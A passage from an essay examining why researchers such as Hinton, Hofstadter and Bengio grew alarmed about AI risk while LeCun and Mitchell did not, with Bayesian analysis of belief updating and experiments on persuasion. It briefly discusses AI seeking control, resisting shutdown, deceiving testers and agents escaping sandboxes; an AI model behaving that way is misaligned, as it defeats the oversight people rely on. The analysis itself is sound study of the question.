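Hinton also cited GPT-4 as evidence that backpropagation may be a better learning method than whatever the brain uses. By his figures, GPT-4 has at most about a hundredth of the brain's 100 trillion connections, yet he reckoned that it held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. An obvious objection is that it was trained on vastly more text than any person could read. Hinton answered that a trained model can also learn new things quickly, which is true but doesn't show that the training itself was efficient.

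Hinton had most of these premises long before he drew the conclusion. Engineers had trained copies of a network in parallel for years, and he had done some of the fundamental work on backpropagation in the 1980s. He lacked a reason to think that the digital design would prove better until he watched his brain-like system fail while PaLM and GPT-4 succeeded. Argument therefore contributed to his change of mind even on the question of timing, where a demonstration alone would seem to explain it. The argument is also weak where it moves from acquiring knowledge faster to being more intelligent. Hinton told Lazarus that when one digital agent learns something, all the others know it instantly, but in 2023 this described how companies could train a model, not how ChatGPT worked during a conversation, when its weights did not change.

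Nothing about weights and voltages implies that such machines would be dangerous. Hinton supported that claim with Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that a capable system will tend to seek control, because more control will usually help it reach its goal, whatever the goal is. Hinton illustrates this with a baby in a highchair who drops a spoon, watches his mother pick it up and drops it again. The baby is learning to control his mother, which will help him get nearly everything else he wants.

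When Lazarus pressed Hinton for the chance that AI would kill billions of people, Hinton first refused to answer and then said 50%, reasoning that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should split his confidence evenly between them. He called this sloppy. By June 2026, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He may have become calmer, but the two numbers are poor evidence of that because the first mostly reflected his ignorance. He now says that developers should be trying to make AI systems that care about people, and that hardly anybody is putting much effort into it.

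### Hofstadter and the rigid machine

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self could arise from lifeless parts. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 interview with Kim, he described growing up with rigid computers that a single typing error could stop. He had seen artificial intelligence as the art of making rigid things behave as if they were fluid. He had seen no reason in principle why machines could not rival people, but had thought it would take hundreds of years and that they would approach human intelligence without passing it.

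In the mid-1960s he had written a program that produced grammatical English by choosing words at random. Some of its sentences were funny and a few sounded almost meaningful, and he wondered what separated them from his own. He decided that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently and over a long time. His program's words failed that test, but by 2023 he thought that the words of the best chatbots mostly passed it. He still came across nonsense, such as a proof by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (for n = 1 it is 4), but he saw less of it as time went on. His test led him down what he called a slippery slope, on which meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking brings some degree of consciousness. He said that nobody knows how far down the slope the present systems are.

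His theory of the self depends on loops, in which a system represents itself, but a language model is feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the network in only one direction to produce each word. This astonished him, because he would never have thought that anything deep could come out of such a network. (There is a loop of sorts, because every word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one.) He added that the human mind might not be as mysterious as he had supposed when he wrote his books.

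Hofstadter's conversion was less sudden than it looked. He told Kim that computer victories at chess and Go, and then machine translation, had already weakened his system of beliefs. In 2014 he told a room of about 20 Google engineers that he was terrified. He feared that creativity, and perhaps consciousness, might turn out to be easy to produce. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, was there and later wrote about it. But between then and 2023 he criticised language models energetically in public, and many people took him for a reliable sceptic.

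In 2023, Hofstadter feared that people would be eclipsed, perhaps in five years, perhaps in 20, by something as far beyond them as they are beyond cockroaches. He thought it was unclear, though conceivable, that it would also destroy them. He said that being overtaken might be all right if it took hundreds of years. So for him the timing is part of the harm, and he needed no separate argument about misaligned goals to conclude that capable machines would lead to a terrible outcome.

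He still did not trust the machines' answers. The Decoder (2023) quotes him warning that it is a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities on the world. But he had been listening to Hinton, and when he and Kim discussed whether humanity had already gone too far, he brought up an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work and compared the importance of AI to that of the wheel.

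### People who saw the same systems and stayed calm

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave Toronto Life his two main reasons for not worrying: AIs will not have destructive "emotions" such as a drive for self-preservation unless people build them in, and he saw no reason why anyone would. This doesn't fully answer Hinton's argument, which doesn't depend on AIs having emotions. A machine whose only goal is to finish a task has some reason to stop people from switching it off first. To answer Hinton, LeCun would have to show that designers can give capable machines goals without this side effect, or that they will never give them goals broad enough for it to matter.

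His other reason is that he thinks large language models are a dead end. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that this is why he left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, at his own company, AMI. If he is right, a machine that writes well is weak evidence that a machine with general human abilities is near, and he had no reason to be as surprised as Bengio was.

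LeCun had not changed his mind by the autumn of 2026. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* after a run of incidents with rogue AI agents. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. (The title is his opinion of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.) Bengio had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from cybersecurity incidents that year. Both men could be right about the facts. A leak explains how an agent could get out, but not why it took the opportunity.

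LeCun now has a company whose prospects depend partly on his being right about language models, and Bengio has a non-profit organisation whose purpose depends on there being a danger. Neither man had his organisation when he took his side in 2023.

Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, is a more interesting case because she learned the field from Hofstadter, heard him say that he was terrified, and saw the same chatbots. In June 2023 she and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in public in Toronto, arguing that AI research does not pose an existential threat. Her objection is largely about measurement. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do and how researchers could test machine cognition better. *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026)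 describes a discussion of one AI test that Mitchell and Riley both used to like and now have mixed feelings about.

If a program can reach right answers differently from the way a person does, a good test score is weaker evidence of its other abilities than the same score would be for a person. Hofstadter inferred from coherent words that there were ideas and thought behind them, and Mitchell objects to that inference. She is right to be cautious about any particular test, but her argument does less to show that the danger is small, because a machine could do great harm without thinking as humans do.

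The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is alarmed by AI's present harms but scorns talk of extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what people inside those companies think but rejects his forecast. This distinction is sensible, since someone who works at a company can learn much more about colleagues' opinions than about what will happen in the future.

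Nick Frosst was Hinton's first employee at Google's AI laboratory in Toronto, and he later co-founded Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. His work reassures him. He told Toronto Life that a model takes in words, does a lot of mathematics and predicts the next word, and that it has no potential to go rogue. When the magazine put the point to Hinton, he said that calling a model a patchwork of other people's text was "as stupid as saying you're composed of bits of animals you eat". Frosst describes the mechanism correctly, but his description doesn't settle how much a program has to work out to predict words well.

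These people all had access to much the same evidence, and several understood the technology as well as anyone, but they were waiting for different things. Hofstadter had a test for meaning, and the chatbots passed it. Bengio was watching for deliberate reasoning, and Hinton for some sign that brains were not the best design. LeCun is waiting for a machine that understands the physical world, and Mitchell for tests that reveal how a machine gets its answers. So a fluent chatbot could change the minds of the first three but have little effect on LeCun and Mitchell.

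### The early cases beside those of 2023

| Person | Trigger | Earlier exposure to the arguments | Claim that moved | Role of testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Hiroshima; his own engineering | Worked them out himself | Response, later danger | Slight |
| Weizenbaum | People's reactions to ELIZA | Knew that programs could fool people | Closest to response | Slight |
| Good | The Perceptron and Hebb's book | Worked them out himself | Danger, later response | Slight |
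| Joy | A talk in a hotel bar; a passage by Kaczynski | Had heard and dismissed them | Timing, then danger | Large, on timing |
| Yudkowsky | Giving up a premise about morality | Already expected superintelligence | Danger | None recorded |
| Carlsmith | Conversations; Bostrom's book | None before 2013 | Danger | Moderate |
| Bengio | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Had read Russell in 2019 | Timing, then danger | Slight at first |
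| Hinton | PaLM, GPT-4, his analog project | Had "kind of ignored" them | Timing, then danger | Slight |
| Hofstadter | ChatGPT and GPT-4, after earlier shocks | Thought human-level AI possible but remote | Timing | Some, from Hinton |

One way to read these cases is that argument convinced people that such machines would be dangerous if they came, and demonstration convinced them that the machines were coming. This fits Bengio well, since he accepted much of the first claim in 2019 but did little about it until he accepted the second. It also fits the earlier converts, most of whom had no machine from which to judge when dangerous ones might arrive.

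Hinton fits the reading if its second part can include an argument about hardware. He also said that until very recently the benefits of AI had looked certain and the risks a long way off, as we would expect on this reading from someone who lacked only the claim about timing. Hofstadter fits badly because he never relied on the first part. Weizenbaum doesn't fit at all, since he feared what people would do with machines that never improved.

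The people who stayed calm provide a further check on this reading. If the conclusion needs both parts, someone who rejects either one should be able to watch any number of chatbots without converting. LeCun, who stayed calm, rejects both. The reading can't explain why a given person accepts either part in the first place. The explanation for that lies in what each person already expected of the machines.

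The two generations differed, but less than the labels suggest. All three converts of 2023 first changed their minds about how soon advanced AI might arrive. Among the earlier six, only Joy had done the same, and he had relied on an inventor's word, while the later three could try the chatbots themselves. On the danger of losing control, however, Bengio and Hinton relied on the same sort of reasoning as Wiener and Bostrom, because the chatbots of early 2023 had not escaped anyone's control.

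### Why conversion stories are weak evidence about causes

Hinton's explanations of his change of mind vary from one interview to another, as Bengio's do. He named PaLM to Lazarus and his work on energy to Toronto Life, while Noema describes an "epiphany" when OpenAI released GPT-4. These could all be true, since several causes often work together, but each interview gives only one. Bengio's figures also vary. His essay gives his old range as decades to centuries, and 5 to 20 years as a 90% interval for human-level AI. In the FAQ, the old range is 20 to 100 years, and 5 to 20 years is a 95% interval for superhuman intelligence. Both show his estimate getting shorter, but they differ on how much.

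Press coverage also contains errors. The BBC reported in a May 2023 headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. Hofstadter was struck by Hinton's regret, yet Hinton told Lazarus in the month he left Google that he didn't really have regrets.

Dates of public statements are more reliable, but people may speak well after they change their minds. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* recounts that in March 2023 CBS News asked Hinton about the chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." Weeks later he was publicly warning of the danger. He may have become much more worried in between, or he may already have been worried but careful about what he said because of his employer. He told Lazarus that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves.

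As with the early cases, most people who did not change their minds left no account of it. LeCun and Mitchell are on record only because they were prominent and willing to argue. Nobody can estimate from conversion essays what fraction of well-informed people the chatbots converted, or whether the chatbots made some people less worried.

The conversions were also not independent of one another. Bengio and Hinton were reacting to the same few products, so their agreement counts for less than if they had had separate evidence, though Bengio told TIME that they reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". The dates support him, since he spoke out in March and Hinton in May. After May the influence became direct. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap" and said that people in this debate rarely change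 sides. Hinton himself had been urged to speak up about his concerns by Roger Grosse, a Toronto colleague.

Speaking up had been risky before. Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter that Bengio signed, told Toronto Life that a year earlier people would have thought you were insane for raising the subject. David Duvenaud, another Toronto professor, started to specialise in AI safety about two years before the magazine's article, when it seemed likely to hurt his students' job prospects, and he worried that colleagues would see him as an "end-of-the-world street-corner guy". He was glad when thousands of researchers signed open letters in early 2023. ChatGPT must have persuaded some of the signatories, but others had probably been worried all along, like Duvenaud, and now had company.

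## How much should an argument or a demonstration change a careful reasoner's mind?

We can check whether a person's old and new opinions about the danger of advanced AI are consistent with each other, even though we can't look up the correct probability of an AI catastrophe to judge whether the new opinion is right. Probability theory limits how a reasonable person can expect her mind to change, and these limits hold whatever the truth about AI turns out to be.

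### Today's credence and tomorrow's

The person in Carlsmith's GPT-6 example has a 42% credence in existential catastrophe, which will rise to 50% if the model turns out "scary smart" and fall to 10% if it doesn't. She can already predict that it will probably rise, since she is 80% sure that the model will be that good. It may seem that she should move to 50% now and save herself the wait. But there is also a 20% chance that the model will disappoint and her credence will drop to 10%. The likely rise is 8 points and the unlikely fall is 32:

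0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and 0.2 × 32 = 6.4

If she averages her possible future credences, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is, she gets 42%, the credence she started with.

This works for any numbers. Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, and write P(H | E) for the probability of H supposing E is true. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The left side is her credence today. The right side is the expected value of her credence tomorrow, if she plans to adopt P(H | E) when she learns E and P(H | not E) when she learns that E is false. Yudkowsky calls this rule conservation of expected evidence. Carlsmith shows that a good reasoner can sometimes predict the direction of her next update, though people often take the rule to mean that she can't. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper should be 99%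 sure that she will soon be slightly more confident. She can't raise her confidence in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall very far.

A person who breaks the rule can lose money for certain. Suppose she says today that even a scary-smart model would put catastrophe at only 20%. She agrees that if the model turns out that way, she will sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. This looks like good business, because she expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her. Then the model arrives, she takes fright, and she is at 50%, so the ticket is now worth $50 to her. The buyer can sell it back to her for $45 and keep $15 whatever happens to the world. (Collecting on such a ticket would be awkward, but the bet exposes the inconsistency all the same.)

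### How much more worried a person can expect to become

Suppose someone's credence in catastrophe is 2%, and she thinks there is a chance q that it will one day reach 20%. Those futures add q × 20% to the average of her future credences, and the other futures can't add less than zero. The average must equal her current credence of 2%, so q can't be more than 10%. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that her credence will ever grow x-fold. For a doubling, the limit is 50%.

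The bound is most restrictive for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad's earlier estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should see at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever meeting evidence that raises it to 0.2%. If that person tried an impressive new model and moved to 1% only because of its ability, they should previously have given a model that good less than a one in fifty thousand chance. Yet many people who dismiss the danger also expect AI to improve quickly. Thorstad has since called his figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating the risk makes methodological sense. The arithmetic can't settle whether he is right about that. The bound also applies to pessimists, so someone 99.99% certain of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

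A person should usually expect evidence to move her towards what she already believes. Carlsmith gives the example of a scientist who doesn't believe in God and expects to die with even less faith than she has now, because she expects each day to pass without a miracle. Similarly, it might seem that someone who thinks AI will probably be harmless should expect to worry less every year, and that she has made a mistake if she worries more.

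Carlsmith gives a counterexample from the researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat on a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign at the one-mile point will tell her so. If there is one, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will reach the one-mile point, see no sign and raise her estimate of the risk to 10%. She can therefore predict, without making a mistake, that she will probably become more worried about something she thinks probably won't happen.

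People who expect advanced AI to arrive, and expect to survive it, are in a similar position to the woman in the boat. Their worry may reasonably rise each year that progress doesn't stall, and fall later if the machines prove safe. But the missing sign only justifies the woman's moving from 8% to 10%. If she is at 50% when she passes the one-mile point, the missing sign can't fully explain the increase.

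Carlsmith applied the bound to his own estimates. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and soon afterwards he had more than doubled it, a change he should have considered less than 50% likely in 2021. This doesn't show that he reasoned badly, since things with less than a 50% chance happen all the time, and he may have received enough worrying evidence in between. But he thought he might have been wrong before, in which case it is "best to just say oops". He also warns against using the bound to keep a new estimate close to an old one just to look consistent. The old figure may have been careless, and most people who give such figures have never worked out what they would believe in every possible future.

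### A convert of 2023 in numbers

Suppose that in 2022 someone thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI will arrive soon, meaning within twenty years. She puts catastrophe at 10% if it does and 1% if it doesn't:

(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.019

Her total risk is 1.9%. Then she tries ChatGPT and GPT-4 and, like Bengio, decides that human-level AI is much closer than she had thought. She raises her 10% to 70% and leaves the rest alone:

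(0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.01) = 0.073

Her risk has almost quadrupled, to 7.3%, and that could well be enough to make her sign an open letter.

Whether a chatbot can justify going from 10% to 70% depends on what she expected beforehand. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, she multiplies her old odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Her odds that human-level AI is near rose from 1:9 to 7:3, a factor of 21. So she has to believe that chatbots this good were 21 times as likely to appear by 2023 if human-level AI is near as if it is far off. That is a lot, but someone who thought fluent conversation would be among the last things machines learned might believe it. LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, would consider good chatbots about equally likely in either case. By the same rule, his factor is close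 to 1, and he should hardly change his mind.

Even if she became certain that human-level AI was coming soon, her total risk would only be 10%. Suppose instead that she announces in the spring of 2023 that she is at 50%. With "soon" at 70%, she must now put the chance of catastrophe, if AI does come soon, at 71%:

(0.7 × 0.71) + (0.3 × 0.01) = 0.50

She started with 10% for that number, so she needs a further reason to raise it to 70%. She may have read about the control of AI and found that nobody knew how to do it. She may have watched a model deceive the people testing it, which bears on danger in a way that fluency doesn't. She may have given weight to Hinton's warning as testimony, or lowered her opinion of how society would respond after seeing companies rush to release rival products. "Soon" could also mean three years or nineteen, and three years leave less time to make a machine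 safe, which is a reason to forecast separately for fast and slow progress. Or perhaps she gave the 10% before she had tried to picture such a machine, and never really believed it.

Any of these might be good enough. A convert who mentions only how well the chatbot writes has not offered one.

### How thinking can change a credence

In all these cases, someone makes an observation. But Yudkowsky became worried because he gave up a premise about morality, and much of the reasoning in Bostrom's book starts from facts its readers already knew. On the standard theory, it is hard to see how an argument that offers no new observation could rationally change anyone's mind.

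If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require a person to be at least as sure of the second as of the first. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating it. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reader could learn new facts from Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, but his reasoning would be no use to her, because she would already know every valid argument.

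No human being knows every logical truth, and it seems absurd to call everyone irrational on that account. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber writes that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber was replying to Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, who had shown that the theory also makes a mess of ordinary science. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly over time, by more than astronomers could account for. They had known this for over half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity explained it, and other physicists found the argument enormously forceful. Write T for Einstein's theory and e for the evidence about Mercury. By Bayes' theorem,

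P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e)

Everyone already knew e, so P(e) and P(e | T) were both 1, and the right side of the formula reduces to P(T). According to the formula, Mercury's orbit should not have made anyone more confident in Einstein's theory. This is the problem of old evidence, and it affects arguments about AI too. Hinton had known for years that copies of a digital network can share what they learn, but he still drew a new and alarming conclusion from it in 2023.

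One possible repair is to use the credence that a physicist would have had in e if he hadn't known it. This is easy for a coin toss, where we can use the credence from just before the coin landed. Glymour objected that there is no single earlier credence to use for Mercury's anomaly, because belief in it grew over decades. Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both had used an approximation that might have produced the whole effect by mistake, and Doolittle didn't confirm the anomaly by another method until 1912.

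Garber traced the problem to the assumption that reasoners are logically omniscient, meaning that they see every consequence of a theory at once. Old evidence could not further change such a reasoner's confidence in a theory, because she would have allowed for it when she first heard the theory. Einstein, who was not logically omniscient, already knew about Mercury's orbit in 1915 but learned that year that his equations implied it.

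Garber's solution is to give that discovery a credence of its own. He treats "the theory entails the evidence" as a single sentence with no inner structure, which may be true or false for all the scientist knows. He proved that a scientist can be unsure of such sentences without breaking the laws of probability, provided that those laws apply only to the few sentences relevant to the problem at hand. In his numerical example, the scientist is already certain of the evidence and divides his confidence like this:

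| | Theory entails the evidence | Theory does not entail it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Theory is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

His credence in the theory is 0.3 + 0.1, or 40%. Then, without observing anything new, he proves that the theory entails the evidence. This rules out everything outside the left column, so his credence rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%.

The weakness of Garber's approach is that the result depends entirely on the numbers in the table. The proof raises his confidence only if he thought the entailment was more likely if the theory was true than if it was false, and Garber admitted that he couldn't find an illuminating way to specify when people should think so. He had shown that an argument may raise a credence, but not that it should. The philosopher Howson rejects the whole approach and holds that the classical theory already has a straightforward solution.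 Other philosophers have replaced strict entailment with a looser explanatory link, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that their versions are either unsound or under-motivated. Glymour agreed with Garber that the discovery of a connection between theory and evidence is what counts, but he thought the nature of the connection mattered much more than anybody's degree of belief.

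I. J. Good, who also proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, had suggested more simply that a person's probabilities can change through thought alone, an idea he came to call dynamic probability. In chess, for example, both players can see the whole board, but a player's confidence that a sacrifice will work still rises and falls as she calculates, before any piece moves. She works towards consistency in her probabilities but never fully reaches it.

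Garber objected that this gives her too little guidance. If she discovers that a theory entails some result, she must make "the theory is true" exactly as probable as "the theory is true and the result occurs". She can lower the first probability, raise the second, or raise both, so the same discovery could leave her less confident in the theory, equally confident, or more confident. He considered the method's failure with old evidence even more serious. When she is already certain of the result, the two probabilities already match, so she has no reason to change either.

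Garrabrant and colleagues have a modern theory in the same spirit, which treats credences as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true. A reasoner meets their standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits from her prices. They proved that a computer program could meet this standard. Such a reasoner would give about a 10% chance that a remote decimal digit of π is 7, until she had time to work it out. On this theory, it can be reasonable to change one's mind just by thinking, but the guarantees concern the long run and don't specify how far a book should change a reader's mind within a few days.

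A reader can estimate roughly how much an argument should change her mind by treating her failure to refute it as evidence. Suppose she gives the danger claim a 10% probability. She thinks that a careful case for it would have a 90% chance of surviving her search for flaws if the claim is true, and a 30% chance if it is false, since clever people can argue well for false claims. If she finds no flaw, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 9 by three, which gives a probability of 25%. But if she is bad at spotting flaws, and 80% of cases for false claims would get past her, she should go only from 10% to about 11%. Someone who has been convinced by many bad books should therefore change her mind only slightly when a good one convinces her. For the same reason, a reader who found no mistake in Bostrom could reasonably stay fairly calm, though this wouldn't justify ignoring him.

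### A test for many changes of mind

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) introduces a test that works even when nobody knows the right credences. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when the credence is 50% and is zero when the person is certain either way. If a person obeys conservation of expected evidence, their average movement over many histories equals their average reduction in uncertainty. If they also always learn the answer in the end, their average movement equals the p(1 − p) they began with.

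Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate this. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 1/4, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the reasoner's credence drops from 1/4 to 0, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

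In the 2019 working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin analyzed more than 3,000 forecasters who revised their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events over time. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' reduction in uncertainty warranted, and people who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount, once the economists had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

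One conversion can't show that a person fails this test, because the equality holds only on average and even a perfectly rational person will sometimes meet surprising evidence. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, and a single jump, even from 0 to 100%, contributes at most 1. They allow a cruder inference from one case. If we know only that a person went from 5% to 100%, a statistician could reject the hypothesis that she is a good Bayesian at the usual 95% level, because a good Bayesian would make that move at most one time in twenty.

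By the same reasoning, a rational person who starts at 1.9% should reach 50%, as the convert did, at most 3.8% of the time. Her change of mind doesn't by itself show that she reasoned badly, because journalists look for people who changed their minds. If a thousand rational people had started at 1.9%, up to 38 of them could have ended at 50%, and journalists would have interviewed those people.

Repeated swings are stronger evidence of faulty reasoning. A rise from 20% to 30% is a 1.5-fold increase, so it should have at most a 2/3 chance of happening. A fall back to 20% raises the person's credence in safety from 70% to 80%, so it should have at most a 7/8 chance. The chance of ten such round trips in a row is then at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about half of one percent. Carlsmith admits that his worry goes up and down from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people may keep only part of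 their evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking of.

Someone who ignores a piece of evidence altogether can still pass the test, because her credences look just like those of a person who never received it. This matters for early warnings such as Russell's book. Augenblick and Rabin's method can detect a population whose credences swing too much after every product launch, but it can't detect people who ignored the book.

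### Is fear at close range information or bias?

Carlsmith expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still alarmed when they did. If his estimates of the danger before and after the improvement differ, he has to decide which one to trust.

Carlsmith mostly trusts the later judgment. Grace once compared calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. A young man who enlists may agree that the trenches will be unpleasant and that some of his friends will die, and still not have taken it in. Carlsmith trusts the soldier to know what a casualty means, though he writes that a journalist may have the more accurate count. On this view, someone who gives a low estimate of the risk before seeing the machine may have left out something she will notice when it is in front of her.

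Fear can also mislead people when they are close to what they fear. A nervous flyer knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't adopt the higher estimate in advance. Carlsmith noticed himself making a similar mistake in April 2023, when he read about an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI agents into a simulated world like *The Sims*, where the agents held a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it made him feel more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation. This was a mistake because he would have predicted such an experiment with great confidence, and a friend had told him months earlier that something like it was coming.

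*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A chatbot's charming reply is weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so it probably changes people's minds too much. A clear sign that capable systems resist control would be stronger evidence, and people might well underreact to it.

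Familiarity can also dull a reaction that ought to be strong. Carlsmith observes that when a machine does something he once expected to find frightening, he is sitting in the same apartment in the same socks, and he struggles to believe this is the moment he had in mind. He still thinks that anyone who would defer to a more frightened future self must also defer to a calmer one. Otherwise she lets experience make her more afraid but never less, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

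*Logical Induction* (2016), which sets out the market theory of credences in full, gives some formal support for deferring to one's later self. Its reasoners learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones because they will have had longer to calculate. That reason doesn't apply to a nervous flyer who becomes more afraid after takeoff without learning anything about the engines.

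How much a demonstration should change someone's mind depends partly on what she would have predicted. If GPT-4 did something she had thought impossible, her alarm reflects new evidence. If she had predicted everything she saw, it doesn't, although it may still show that she had never thought through her earlier estimate. A nervous flyer can check whether her fear is justified by looking up how often planes crash. No such record exists for machines more capable than people, and Carlsmith calls his own preference for the closer view a judgement call.

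## How far do arguments about AI risk move people when it is measured?

Unlike conversion stories, an experiment can show how often an argument works, because it also includes the people who read the argument and didn't change their minds. The usual method is to ask people how worried they are, give them something to read or hear, and ask again. It helps to give some of them an irrelevant text for comparison, since people may change their answers just from being asked twice.

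### Essays and short texts

In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tested whether essays could make more than 3,600 of his readers more concerned about AI risk, and published the findings on Slate Star Codex as *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays, including one by Alexander, argued that advanced AI could be dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The AI essays did better than the placebo, but no AI essay did reliably better than another.

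Alexander also asked readers about separate steps of the argument. Their rating of how likely human-level AI was before 2100 rose from 5.7 to 5.9, and their rating of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8. Written argument may change people's views about the danger of AI more than their views about its timing, though both shifts are small.

When Alexander asked again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. Only 2,347 people answered that time, and they may have been the ones who liked the subject. One commenter also suspected that readers might agree more readily with a blogger they admire while he is trying to convince them. Alexander had partly guarded against this by letting half the sample skip the first questionnaire, so that they had no earlier number to raise, and their results were the same. But his sample was still limited to his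 readers, of whom only about 2% had never heard of the debate and 60% knew it fairly well.

The research group AI Impacts polled the general public and got much messier results. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in all. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect and people were just inconsistent, a gap at least this large between raised and lowered estimates would still appear about one time in fifteen.

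In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in eighty. So AI Impacts has somewhat better evidence that counterarguments reduce worry than that arguments increase it, although the evidence about counterarguments comes from just 40 people.

One of the eleven texts was a decoy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising participants' estimates of the risk, yet they rated it the third most compelling. The ratings were hard to interpret in general. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, but lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

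Testimony, in the form of a text about expert opinion, did worst of all. Participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but the participants' own estimates averaged 24%. A commenter suggested that many of them lowered their estimates towards the experts' number. If so, they responded reasonably, and testimony can calm people who start out more worried than the experts.

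The texts that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. Texts about hostile new agents raised them less. Campaigners have found something similar. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction engage the public less than warnings of nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. However, warnings of catastrophe don't seem to make people worry less about nearer harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments, and the University of Zurich reports that people who saw apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present harms.

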